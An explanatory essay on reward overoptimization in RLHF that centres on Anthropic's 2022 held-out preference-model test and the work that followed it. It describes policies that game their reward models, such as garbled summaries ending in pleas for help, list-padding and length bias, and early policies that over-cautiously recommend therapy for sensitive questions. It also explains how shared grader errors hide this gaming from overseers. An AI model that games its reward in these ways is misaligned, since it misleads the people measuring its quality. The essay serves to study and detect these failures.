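# Held-out preference models as a test for reward overoptimization in Anthropic's 2022 RLHF paper

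## Why a policy needs a grader it was not trained against

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Asking people to rate every response during training would take far too long, so developers first train a separate model to predict which responses people will like, and use its predictions as ratings. These predictions contain errors, and the language model's ratings can rise because of those errors as well as because its responses improve. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, described how to detect gains that come from errors by grading the language model with a second rating model that played no part in its training.

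### The training loop

Bai and colleagues first collected comparisons from crowdworkers, whom they hired through online job platforms to chat with a language model. At each turn, the worker saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response. The researchers dropped the comparisons in which workers expressed only the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally.

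The researchers train a preference model, which many papers call a reward model, on these choices. It is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the score. Training adjusts it until the better response in each comparison tends to score higher than the worse one.

The next step trains the policy, the language model that will eventually talk to users. The policy writes a response, the preference model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. No person reads the responses at this stage. Bai and colleagues used about 137,000 prompts from their human data and 369,000 written by a language model.

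The sequence has changed little since. Lambert's introductory book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adds an earlier stage called instruction tuning, which is supervised training on example answers. Bai and colleagues did not use that stage.

### What a score means

A formula links scores to human choices. If response A scores r(A) and response B scores r(B), the predicted probability that a person will prefer A is

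P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, and a lead of 2 points raises it to about 88%.

A preference model predicts which of two responses people will prefer using only the difference between their scores. Adding the same constant to both scores, such as turning 4 and 3 into 104 and 103, therefore leaves the prediction unchanged. If one preference model gives a policy 2.5 and another gives it 1.9, those scores can't be compared directly, because the models may have different zero points. We can instead compare how far each score has risen since training began. For this reason, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted the scores of every reward model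 they studied so that the untrained policy averaged zero.

Elo ratings, familiar from chess, express preference model scores in different units, with one score point equal to about 174 Elo points. Bai and colleagues used Elo for crowdworkers' actual preferences and scores for the preference model's predictions, so a rising score is a prediction that people can check. If a policy gains 1 point, crowdworkers should prefer its responses to those of its starting version about 73% of the time, which puts it about 174 Elo points higher.

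Preference models predicted human preferences well on responses like those in their training data. Models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, and those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. But training the policy makes its responses less like the ones in that data.

### How far the policy has moved

Researchers measure that movement with the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. They sample responses from the trained policy and, for each one, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained policy and its probability under the initial policy. The average of these logarithms is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At 10 nats, a typical response from the trained policy is about 22,000 times more likely than it was under the initial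 policy.

The quantity that training raises usually includes a charge for this distance:

total reward = preference model score − λ × KL divergence

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI study, gives two reasons for the KL penalty. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Its weight, λ, varies widely between projects. Stiennon and colleagues set λ to 0.05, and their final policies had KL divergences of 14 and 18 nats from the starting policy, so the penalty subtracted a little under 1 point from the reward. Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.001, and their KL divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty was less than 0.1 points, and they thought it might be unnecessary. Anthropic's policies were therefore trained almost entirely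 on the preference model's score.

A developer can also optimize against a preference model without training the policy. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence from the original policy is given by log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.2 nats for n = 64. Doubling n adds at most about 0.7 nats, so best-of-n rarely reaches a large divergence. Reinforcement learning can reach a much larger one because each update builds on the last. Gao and colleagues warn that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization between the two methods, because reinforcement learning needs far more of it for the same effect.

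### Overoptimization

A preference model learns from a limited set of comparisons, which cover a small part of what a policy could write. To find errors in their reward models, Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them. When the edit made a summary shorter, human judges preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the larger model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, so the model was biased toward length. The researchers also took summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. This raised the smaller model's score about two times in three.

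Errors like these do little harm until a policy is trained to raise the preference model's score. Training then reinforces responses that the preference model overrates along with the good ones. Overoptimization means raising the score beyond the point where it tracks real quality. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Definitions of overoptimization vary in strictness. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the regime in which a higher score strictly lowers true quality. Bai and colleagues use the term more loosely, for a policy whose score is higher than its quality warrants. Such a policy may still be improving, but by less than the rise in its score would indicate.

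Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty to optimize some harder than others, and had people compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, until the reward model's predictions ran opposite to human preferences. One policy, with a KL divergence of 250 nats from its starting point, summarized a man's wish to learn gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Many of its other summaries ended in a misspelled plea for help. These pleas look like an exaggerated form of the "What should I do?" error, though the link is a guess.

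The training score could not have revealed this decline. A response's score is q + e, where q is the score it would get if the preference model agreed perfectly with people, and e is the model's error. Training raises the average of this sum. If the average rises by 3 points, the training curve looks the same whether quality rose by 3 and the error stayed constant, or quality fell by 1 and the error grew by 4.

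Testing the policy on new prompts does not solve the problem either, because the same preference model still grades the answers. Developers normally use examples kept out of training to catch overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples. But a policy that has learned to pad its answers will pad them on new prompts too, and the preference model will overrate them there. Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF. An overoptimized policy does get better at earning the score, even on validation data, but the score no longer matches what users want.

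The preference model used in training gives a response a score of q + e, where q is the response's quality and e is the model's error. The policy can raise this score by increasing e instead of q, so checking its progress requires a different grader. A second preference model, trained on different comparisons, gives the same response a score of q + e′, and the policy was not trained to increase e′. If the two errors are unrelated, the policy can increase e without changing e′, so the second score keeps tracking quality while the first rises above it. Real preference models share some errors, and the more they share, the less overoptimization we can detect by comparing their scores.

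### What it costs to ask people again

The most direct check is to have crowdworkers compare snapshots of the policy saved during training with the initial version, then compare the resulting Elo gains with those the preference model predicted. Bai and colleagues call this a rigorous way to study the problem, but say it can be "slow and expensive".

Measuring overoptimization with human judges takes a lot of labor. Suppose people prefer a newer snapshot of the policy 55% of the time. Distinguishing that from an even split by two standard errors takes about 400 comparisons. In *WebGPT*, an OpenAI project that trained the language model GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) reported that each comparison took about 10 minutes. At that rate, evaluating one snapshot takes about 67 hours. Choosing between two chat responses is surely quicker than checking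 an answer against its references, but a curve needs many snapshots, and every new training run needs its own curve. Gao and colleagues blame the expense of human judgments for the lack of careful measurements of overoptimization, and in their own experiments they replaced the human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model.

### The precedent in WebGPT

The WebGPT team had already substituted a "validation" reward model for human evaluation in December 2021. They wanted to know how answer quality changed with the amount of data, model size and the number of answers sampled, but human evaluation was too noisy and expensive to cover every combination. The validation model had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the team trained it on a separate split of the data.

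In best-of-n sampling, the policy produced n answers to each question, and the original reward model picked the one it scored highest. The validation reward model, which had no part in that choice, then scored the answer, and the team averaged these scores over many questions.

Nakano and colleagues checked the resulting predictions against human judgments. Human judges preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer 68% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.75 points. The validation model predicted human preference well for n up to 64. They expected it to overestimate human preference beyond some larger n, because it would eventually be overoptimized too. The procedure never selects answers by the validation score, so this could happen only through errors that the two reward models share.

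WebGPT also limited the finding to cases without reinforcement learning. Its comparisons came mainly from policies that imitated human demonstrations or used best-of-n. The paper suggested that this may have made the reward model more robust to best-of-n than to reinforcement learning, which it found could easily overoptimize the reward model. Training of its largest reinforcement learning policy stopped at about 12 nats, compared with 3.2 for best-of-64. WebGPT therefore supports using a held-out grader under fairly gentle optimization, but doesn't show how such a grader behaves when a policy trains against the grader's counterpart for hundreds of thousands of samples. Bai and colleagues tested that case four months later, using a 50:50 split of their comparison data.

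## How the split-data experiment was run and what it found

### Splitting the comparisons

Bai and colleagues ran the test on their "static" dataset, which they collected in two parts. For the first, crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter language model trained to behave as if every conversation began with examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They made 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons, the latter from conversations in which they tried to provoke harmful responses. The researchers then trained a preference model on this data and used it to collect the second part by best-of-n sampling, usually with n = 16. This added 52,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 red-teaming comparisons. The whole dataset held about 140,000 comparisons, just over two thirds of them about helpfulness.

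The researchers split the dataset into two halves of about 70,000 comparisons each and trained a separate set of preference models on each half. The train preference models supplied the reward during RLHF, while the test preference models only scored the policies.

For other experiments, Bai and colleagues trained on 95% of the dataset and held out 5%. A test preference model trained on that 5% would have learned from only 7,000 comparisons. It would have been much less accurate than the train preference model, and that difference alone could have caused a gap between their scores. Equal halves avoid this problem, and halving the data lowers accuracy by at most about one percentage point, according to a formula Bai and colleagues fitted to the accuracy of preference models trained on helpfulness data.

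The researchers used each half to train preference models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before. Every preference model began as an ordinary language model, then trained on comparisons built from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and finally on its half of the crowdworkers' comparisons. The researchers made only one pass through the data, to limit memorization. Because only the crowdworkers' comparisons were split, a train preference model and a test preference model of the same size have most of their training in common.

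### Training and grading the policies

The researchers trained policies in the same seven sizes using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that makes training more stable by limiting how far each round of updates can move a policy. The test preference models scored each policy throughout training, but those scores were not part of the reward.

Bai and colleagues ran two experiments this way. In one, all seven policies trained against the same 52B train preference model, so only the policy size varied. In the other, each policy trained against a train preference model of its own size, from 13M to 52B. In each experiment, all seven test preference models scored all seven policies, giving 49 evaluations.

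The main settings were:

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient (λ) | 0.001 | Penalizes distance from the initial policy, very lightly |
| PPO clipping | 0.2 | Limits how far one round of updates can move the policy |
| Passes over each response | 2 | More passes typically made training more stable |
| Learning rate | 1% of the pretraining rate | Rises gradually over the first 25,000 samples |
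| Entropy bonus | None | Would have rewarded varied responses |
| Maximum response length | 32 tokens | Stops responses at about 25 words |

The length limit affects how far the results generalize. Bai and colleagues allowed 128 tokens in their other experiments. Preference models often overrate long answers, and a policy that can write only 25 words has little room to exploit that error. Policies that write full-length answers may therefore start exploiting a preference model sooner, or in different ways.

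To compare scores from different preference models, the researchers had to give them a common zero point. They ran each preference model on a held-out set of several thousand samples and subtracted its average:

adjusted score = score − the preference model's average score on the held-out set

Suppose one preference model scores a policy at 2.5 and the held-out samples at 1.0 on average, while another scores them at 1.9 and 0.4. Subtracting the held-out average gives an adjusted score of 1.5 in both cases, so the policy scores equally far above the held-out samples under both models.

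This procedure, which Bai and colleagues call mean removal, corrects for different zero points but not for different scales. Two preference models can both have an average score of zero while one's scores are spread twice as widely as the other's. Gao and colleagues both shifted and rescaled the scores of their proxy reward models. A difference in scale should matter little when the train and test preference models have the same size and amount of data. It matters more when a 13M preference model and a 52B one grade the same policy.

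### Where the scores separate

In every run, the train and test scores agreed closely at first and later diverged, with the test score lower. Bai and colleagues' main example used 52B preference models for both training and testing. Training was robust up to about 150,000 samples, after which the train preference model scored the policy higher on average than the test preference model did. Policies of other sizes showed a similar pattern when trained and tested with 52B preference models.

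The early agreement helps to rule out some explanations. If the test preference model simply gave lower scores, the gap would have been there from the start. If it used a narrower scale, the gap would have grown in proportion to the score from the beginning of training. Repeated prompts are also an unlikely cause, because the researchers had several hundred thousand prompts, enough to reach 150,000 samples without repeating any. Most likely, as Bai and colleagues argue, the policy had begun to exploit errors particular to the train preference model. They could have checked this further by swapping the roles of the two halves, but they do not report doing so.

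The figure of 150,000 applies only to this setup and is not a general limit on safe training. A higher learning rate or more passes over each response would change the policy more per sample. Bai and colleagues conclude that RLHF becomes gradually less robust as scores rise, so the figure does not mark a sudden change.

They attribute this to a shortage of high-scoring responses in the comparison data, and their other results fit that explanation. Among comparisons in which both responses scored above a threshold, preference model accuracy fell as the threshold rose. They suggest this happened because good responses are harder to tell apart, the data contains fewer of them, and two good responses tend to have similar scores. A later preference model, trained on all their data, was also less accurate on responses from better policies. It predicted crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time for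 responses from the original language model, 70% for the best-of-16 responses and 67% for responses from RLHF policies.

Harmlessness may account for a large share of the problem. At an earlier stage of the project, Bai and colleagues plotted a 52B policy's scores separately for red-teaming and helpfulness prompts. The scores rose to the upper tail of those in the comparison data on red-teaming prompts but stayed within the usual range on helpfulness prompts. Policies from this period often gave the same exaggerated answers to sensitive questions, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had overoptimized harmlessness while probably underoptimizing helpfulness. If the train and test scores average over both kinds of prompt, the overall gap could be modest even if the gap on red-teaming prompts is large.

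Collecting comparisons from the latest policies and retraining the preference model could remedy a shortage of high-scoring data. To test this, Bai and colleagues trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons from the original language model and another using the same number drawn evenly from all three sources. Crowdworkers preferred the second policy. This result is consistent with a shortage of high-scoring data, but the mixed data may also have improved the preference model's judgment of ordinary responses.

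### A lag, not a reported fall

A gap can open between the train and test scores while both are still rising, or because the test score has started to fall. The second case would be much worse, because further training would be making the policy worse by the test preference model's standard. Bai and colleagues report only that the test score ends up lower than the train score, not that it falls.

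Other researchers read the result the same way. In *Helping or Herding?*, a Google study of errors in reward models, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) write that RLHF improves scores on both preference models, but that a gap emerges between them as the policy moves away from its starting point. Lambert makes the stronger claim that improvements on the train preference model eventually fail to transfer to the test preference model. Taken literally, this means that the test score levels off rather than declines.

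As a hypothetical example, suppose a policy has gained 3 points on the train preference model and 2 points on the test preference model. The train score predicts that people will prefer the policy to its starting version 95% of the time, and the test score predicts 88%. The train score is too optimistic, but the policy has improved a great deal by either measure. If more training raises the gains to 4 and 2.2 points, the gap grows from 1 point to 1.8, but the policy has still improved slightly according to the test preference model.

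A developer who stopped training at the first sign of a gap could therefore give up real improvement. The gap shows that the train score has become unreliable, but the direction of the test score is the better guide to whether more training helps. Even the test score may be too high. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both preference models were built from language models pretrained on the same data, so the gap may understate how much the policy exploits its reward.

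The experiment found overoptimization only in the looser sense that Bai and colleagues use. It did not reproduce the decline in quality that Stiennon and colleagues found with human judges. Anthropic's policies may not have trained long enough for quality to decline, or the test preference model may have failed to detect the decline.

### Are larger preference models more robust?

Bai and colleagues' other main conclusion is that larger preference models are more robust than smaller ones. As one argument for this, they took every policy after 200,000 training samples and plotted the score that each test preference model gave it. Scores differed more between small and large policies when the test preference model was larger, which they took as a sign of robustness.

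A preference model's ability to tell policies apart is different from its ability to resist exploitation. A teacher who gives strong essays 90 and weak ones 50 separates students more clearly than one who gives them 75 and 65, but we can't tell from these marks which teacher a student could more easily learn to fool. No policy in the grid was trained against the test preference models, so the grid can't show how well those models would resist exploitation if they were used for training.

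The steeper slopes may also partly reflect the scale of the scores, which subtracting the mean doesn't change. A small preference model that can't distinguish good responses from bad ones will give most of them similar scores, so its slope will be shallow even if no policy has exploited it.

Bai and colleagues add that the result agrees with their calibration studies. Those studies used ordinary held-out comparisons, so they are a reason to trust large preference models on familiar responses, but not on those a policy produces after long training.

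The experiment with matched sizes gives more direct evidence, because it used small preference models as training targets. Policies trained against them eventually received low scores from the 52B test preference model. But these policies were also small, which made them harder to keep stable, and the researchers cut some runs short. Almost all the comparison data came from 52B language models, so responses from much smaller policies also differed from what all the preference models had been trained on. Any of these problems could have lowered the scores. Gao and colleagues later avoided this ambiguity by keeping the policy's size constant.

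Bai and colleagues compared the two experiments with each other, which removes much of the confusion. For example, one 13M policy trained against a 13M preference model, and another trained against the 52B one. The policies are the same size, so the main difference is the preference model that supplied the reward. The policies trained against small preference models eventually got lower 52B test scores. This is the paper's best evidence that small preference models make worse training targets.

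Even this comparison somewhat favors the large preference model. The 52B test preference model has the same size and early training as the 52B train preference model, so it probably makes many of the same mistakes and may overrate policies trained against that model.

A small preference model might also be a bad training target because it is easy to exploit, or because it is inaccurate from the outset and rewards the wrong behavior even under light training. Bai and colleagues write that poor performance appears "eventually", which points toward exploitation, because inaccuracy alone should hold the policy back from the start. But the two problems are hard to separate with a single outside grader.

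A cleaner test would train policies of one size against preference models of every size, and grade each policy with a test preference model that matches its train preference model. If larger preference models resist exploitation better, their train and test scores should diverge only after a larger rise in the train score. The main train–test curves that Bai and colleagues published use 52B preference models for both training and testing, so they show when the scores diverge at that size but not whether they diverge sooner with smaller preference models. Bai and colleagues are probably right that larger preference models are more robust, but the experiment doesn't show how much further a policy can safely train against one.

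## Which errors the test preference model can and cannot detect

Bai and colleagues warn that their split-data experiments are not conclusive, because the train and test preference models "may exhibit correlated robustness failures". Both models may overrate the same bad responses, and such errors produce no gap between their scores.

### Shared errors cancel out

A simple model shows what the gap can reveal. It is only an illustration, which nobody has fitted to Anthropic's data. It splits the rise in each score since the start of training into three parts:

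train gain = human gain + shared error + train model's own error

test gain = human gain + shared error + test model's own error

The human gain is the rise that people's actual preferences would justify. The shared error is the overestimate that both preference models make. Subtracting the test gain from the train gain leaves

gap = train model's own error − test model's own error

Training does nothing to raise the test model's own error, so that error should stay close to zero on average. The gap between the two models' scores then roughly equals the train model's own error, however large their shared error is.

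Suppose a policy has a human gain of 1.5 points, the shared error adds 0.8, and the train model's own error adds another 0.7:

| Measure | Gain | Predicted win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference | 1.5 | 82% |
| Test preference model | 2.3 | 91% |
| Train preference model | 3.0 | 95% |

The train score is 1.5 points too high, but the gap between the train and test scores is 0.7 points. A developer who uses the test score instead of the train score therefore removes less than half of the overestimate. If both preference models shared the whole 1.5-point error, they would both predict a 95% win rate and there would be no gap.

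Shared errors can also make a developer stop training too late, because the test score can keep rising after quality has begun to fall. For example, if further training lowers the human gain by 0.2 points but raises the shared error by 0.3, the test score still rises by 0.1.

### What the two halves have in common

The size of the shared error depends on how much the two preference models have in common. Anthropic trained them on different comparisons, but both sets came from the same crowdworkers, who followed the same instructions and compared responses from the same language models. The two preference models also had the same early training.

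Bai and colleagues found that about 20 crowdworkers had produced roughly 80% of the data, so one person's habits could easily appear in both halves. The researchers told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. A preference model trained on either half could learn to reward links whether or not they work.

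A preference model that rewards dead links correctly predicts crowdworkers' choices, but it overrates those responses by the standard of a reader who clicks on the links. By that standard, the training and test preference models share an error, so neither the test model nor asking the same crowdworkers again would reveal it.

Language models wrote all the responses in both halves of the data, which is another source of shared error. Bai and colleagues also tried their preference models on two human-written answers to a question about US presidential elections. One admitted ignorance, and the other gave a confident explanation with subtle mistakes. The preference models strongly favored the confident answer. The researchers suggest that this text was too unlike the training data. A preference model trained on either half of that data would have the same weakness.

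The red-teaming instructions probably caused a shared error too. Workers picked the more harmful response, so the data included examples of what to avoid but little about what an excellent answer to a sensitive question looks like. A flat refusal is easy to produce and earns a high harmlessness score, which may be why some early policies were so quick to recommend therapy. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. A test preference model trained on the other half of the same data would probably have overrated the therapy advice as well, but this is an inference, because they do not report grading those policies with one.

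Pretraining can leave biases that later training on preferences does not remove. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma, the open language models from Meta and Google. They had each model score single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while Gemma-based ones ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher.

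Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the underlying language models before any preference training. It persisted when they trained their own reward models from both language models, using identical data and settings. Neither leaning is a mistake in itself, and one-word answers are very different from chat responses. But two reward models built from the same language model would lean the same way, so comparing them would not reveal the leaning.

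### How much shared pretraining hides

Eisenstein and colleagues, who warned that Anthropic's design may understate how far policies exploit their reward, measured the effect of pretraining directly. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. One of the three tasks used Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, and the other two involved summarization.

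The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out comparisons. For the largest size on the helpfulness task, accuracy averaged 69.2% with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. A developer looking only at accuracy would have had little reason to choose one model over another.

The reward models disagreed much more about optimized responses. When one reward model picked the best of several responses, the others scored its choice lower than it did, and those with a different pretraining seed gave the lowest scores. This gap persisted in the larger models. Reinforcement learning on summarizing Reddit posts also made the reward models disagree more about how to rank the policy's outputs. The disagreement was greatest between models with different pretraining seeds and when the KL penalty was weak, as Anthropic's was.

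Anthropic's test preference model most resembles the graders in the T5 study that shared a pretraining seed with the reward model choosing the responses, and those graders scored the chosen responses too high. However, the T5 reward models that shared a seed were also trained on identical comparisons, whereas Anthropic's preference models were trained on separate halves of the data, which should make their errors less alike. Even the T5 models with different seeds had the same architecture and were pretrained on text from the same corpus, so a grader with a different architecture and pretraining corpus might disagree more.

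### Ensembles and the errors they keep

If reward models make different mistakes, a developer can train the policy against several at once. An ensemble combines their scores, for example by taking the average or the median, so each model's mistakes count for less.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models helped, especially when their members had different pretraining seeds. They tested best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries, with a larger T5 model as the grader. The grader rated the chosen summary above the starting policy's 90% of the time when it was selected with an ensemble of five models with different pretraining seeds, 87.3% when the five shared a pretraining seed, and 85.3% with a single reward model.

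But an ensemble keeps any error that its members share. In the helpfulness task, about 8% of the responses in the human data were lists, and lists were no more common among preferred responses than among rejected ones. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that doubled in length and copied more from the original post, while policies trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries that left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that policies move so far from the training data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

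They identified these problems by examining the outputs, then tracked simple features such as length and list format throughout training. Any developer can do the same with little effort, and a sudden rise in lists is visible even if every grader approves of it. However, this method only detects changes in features that someone has thought to measure.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) were more optimistic in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Their ensembles also had five reward models, all fine-tuned from the same pretrained model on the same data. The policy's reward was either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n sampling, neither method showed any overoptimization, even with 12,500 responses per prompt. With PPO, both methods needed a small KL penalty as well to prevent it.

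Coste and colleagues' setup left out some important sources of error that reward models share. They used a gold reward model in place of human labelers, so its biases counted as the truth. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate human disagreement. Random mistakes tend to average out over a large dataset, but a bias that many labelers share, such as a liking for impressive-looking links, pushes every reward model trained on their labels in the same direction. This probably explains part of the difference from the T5 study, which used human labels.

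### The human check that Anthropic did run

If crowdworkers had compared snapshots of the split-data policies, subtracting the improvement they judged from the improvement in test score would have given a rough estimate of the error shared by the training and test preference models. Bai and colleagues report no such check for those policies. They did check their later "online" policies this way, using a preference model that was trained partly on comparisons of recent policies' responses.

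The preference model predicted significantly larger Elo gains for these policies than crowdworkers' choices implied, even though its training data included responses from similar policies.

Much of the discrepancy arose because the predictions and the human results came from different kinds of conversation. For the predictions, each policy wrote one response at the end of a conversation that other models had generated. Crowdworkers held whole conversations in which the policies under comparison wrote every reply. When the researchers had the preference model score the crowdworkers' conversations, its predictions came much closer to the human results.

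Some of the rest may come from adding up gains. Suppose a preference model correctly predicts that policy A leads B by 2 points and that B leads C by 2 points. Its scores then imply that A leads C by 4 points and should win 98% of the time, but people's preferences may not add up this way, so the real lead may be smaller. The remaining explanation is that the preference model overrated the policy's responses. Bai and colleagues did not separate these last two causes.

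A test preference model would not have detected the problem with the conversations. It scores the same responses to the same prompts as the train preference model, so unrepresentative prompts can make both models' scores misleading without creating a gap between them. The human check measured only helpfulness, so it can't show whether the preference model was still overrating cautious answers to sensitive questions.

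### Held-out graders in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still grade policies with held-out reward models, but many now use a separate, often larger model instead of splitting their data. In *APLOT*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) used this approach to test a new method of training reward models. They trained 8-billion-parameter reward models based on Llama and used them for best-of-n sampling on 300 prompts. A 27-billion-parameter reward model based on Gemma then graded the chosen responses. With several existing methods, the grader's scores leveled off or fell once the KL divergence passed 2 nats, which corresponds to choosing among about 19 responses, but with the new method they kept rising up to 405 responses.

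This grader had a different base model from the models it was used to check. But it came from Skywork, the project that also released the preference data used to train the smaller models, so it was probably trained on many of the same comparisons. Anthropic's test preference model was trained on separate comparisons, but it shared its pretraining with the preference model it was used to check.

A test model can also miss overoptimization if it was trained on the same preference data as the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues graded their policies with a large T5 model trained on the same preference data as their reward models, and also with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen that data. With PaLM 2 as the grader, they found more cases in which heavier optimization made the policy worse.

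A large grader isn't necessarily accurate. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models mainly on picking the one correct response out of four. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 75.8 out of 100, while a newer 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 84.1. Malik and colleagues also found that RLHF can work much worse when the reward model and the policy come from different model families. Because the grader's scores never train the policy, this is a reason to look for independence in the grader rather than in the reward model used for training.

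Even graders from different companies can make similar mistakes. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) asked several language models whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. But all the language models matched the human labels only 70% to 74% of the time. Two judges who are each right 72% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would agree only about 60% of the time. Some of the human labels are surely wrong, so the two models may share fewer mistakes than these figures suggest, but the models are clearly far from independent.

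"Held-out" can also refer to the prompts instead of the grader. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon turned an open base model into an assistant, with RLHF as the last stage. They tracked what they called a held-out reward-model score on prompts from Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult requests. The prompts were not in the training set, but the scores came from the same Skywork reward model used to train the policy. A rising score shows that the policy's gains carry over to new prompts, but not that the responses are better.

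Chang and colleagues did use a separate grader. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic language model, compared responses from before and after RLHF with a fixed opponent's. The win rate rose from 83% to 89% on hard prompts and from 39% to 53% on creative writing. This is much better evidence of real improvement than the reward curve. But two measurements can't show when during training the reward began to rise faster than quality, which Anthropic's repeated test scores were designed to find.

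### A gap is not a measure of harm

An error in the reward can create a gap between the train and test scores without making the policy worse. Suppose the train preference model correctly identifies excellent responses but scores them 1 point too high. The policy learns to write excellent responses, so users are better off, even though its train score rises above its test score.

Some reward errors even help training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyzed policy gradient methods, the family of algorithms that includes PPO, and sorted reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre response had 0.8, and all others had −1. The policy was initially more likely to write the mediocre response than the best one. When it trained on the true rewards, it first stalled on the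 mediocre response. When the researchers wrongly gave that response −1, the policy went straight to the best one.

They also proved that errors about sufficiently unlikely responses have little effect on training, but the guarantee requires the initial probability of those responses to be exponentially small in the length of training. This makes it less reassuring for RLHF, where overoptimization tends to appear in long runs and a policy may have time to discover responses that were once very rare. The theory also assumes a simplified policy answering a single prompt.

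Errors in the train preference model can also do harm without creating a gap between the train and test scores. Both preference models score only the responses that the policy writes. If the train preference model badly underrates an excellent kind of response, the policy may never learn to produce it, and both models will give similar scores to the mediocre responses it writes instead.

Shang and colleagues compared 13 reward models by training policies against them and grading the results with another reward model, ArmoRM, that they had kept out of training. They looked at how much each policy's ArmoRM score rose. Comparing the gaps between training and held-out gains could have given a different ranking. Suppose training against one reward model raises the training score by 4 points and the held-out score by 2.5, while training against another raises them by 2 and 1.8. The first has a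 gap of 1.5 points and the second only 0.2, but the first has produced the better policy according to the held-out grader.

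## Gao et al.'s scaling laws and how they relate to the split-data test

A held-out preference model can show that a policy's training score is too high, but not by how much, because nobody knows the policy's true score. In October 2022, six months after Anthropic's paper, Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by running a simulation in which they treated one reward model's scores as the true scores.

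### A simulation with a known truth

This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. A policy generated pairs of responses, each pair to the same prompt, and the gold model labeled 100,000 pairs, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. The researchers held out 10,000 pairs and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the gold model.

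The gold model is right by definition, so the scores obey a simple equation:

proxy gain = gold gain + proxy error

The gap between the two gains is therefore the proxy's whole error. Unlike in Anthropic's test, none of it cancels out.

The drawback is that the gold model's biases count as the truth, as they do in the later ensemble experiments of Coste and colleagues. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup misses any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They cite an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Anthropic's test could also miss that kind of error.

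Anthropic trained its preference models on the judgments of real people, who are inconsistent. Gao et al. trained their proxies on a gold model's labels, which were perfectly consistent. The gold model also belonged to the same GPT-3 family as the proxies, which may have made it easier to imitate than a crowdworker. The simulation is therefore better evidence about the shape of overoptimization than about how far one can safely train a real policy.

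### Why scores rise with the square root of KL

Both papers measure a policy's distance from its starting point as d, the square root of the KL divergence. Bai and colleagues found that preference model scores rose roughly linearly with d, so doubling the gain in score takes about four times the KL divergence. Policies of different sizes, trained and graded with the same preference models, followed roughly parallel lines.

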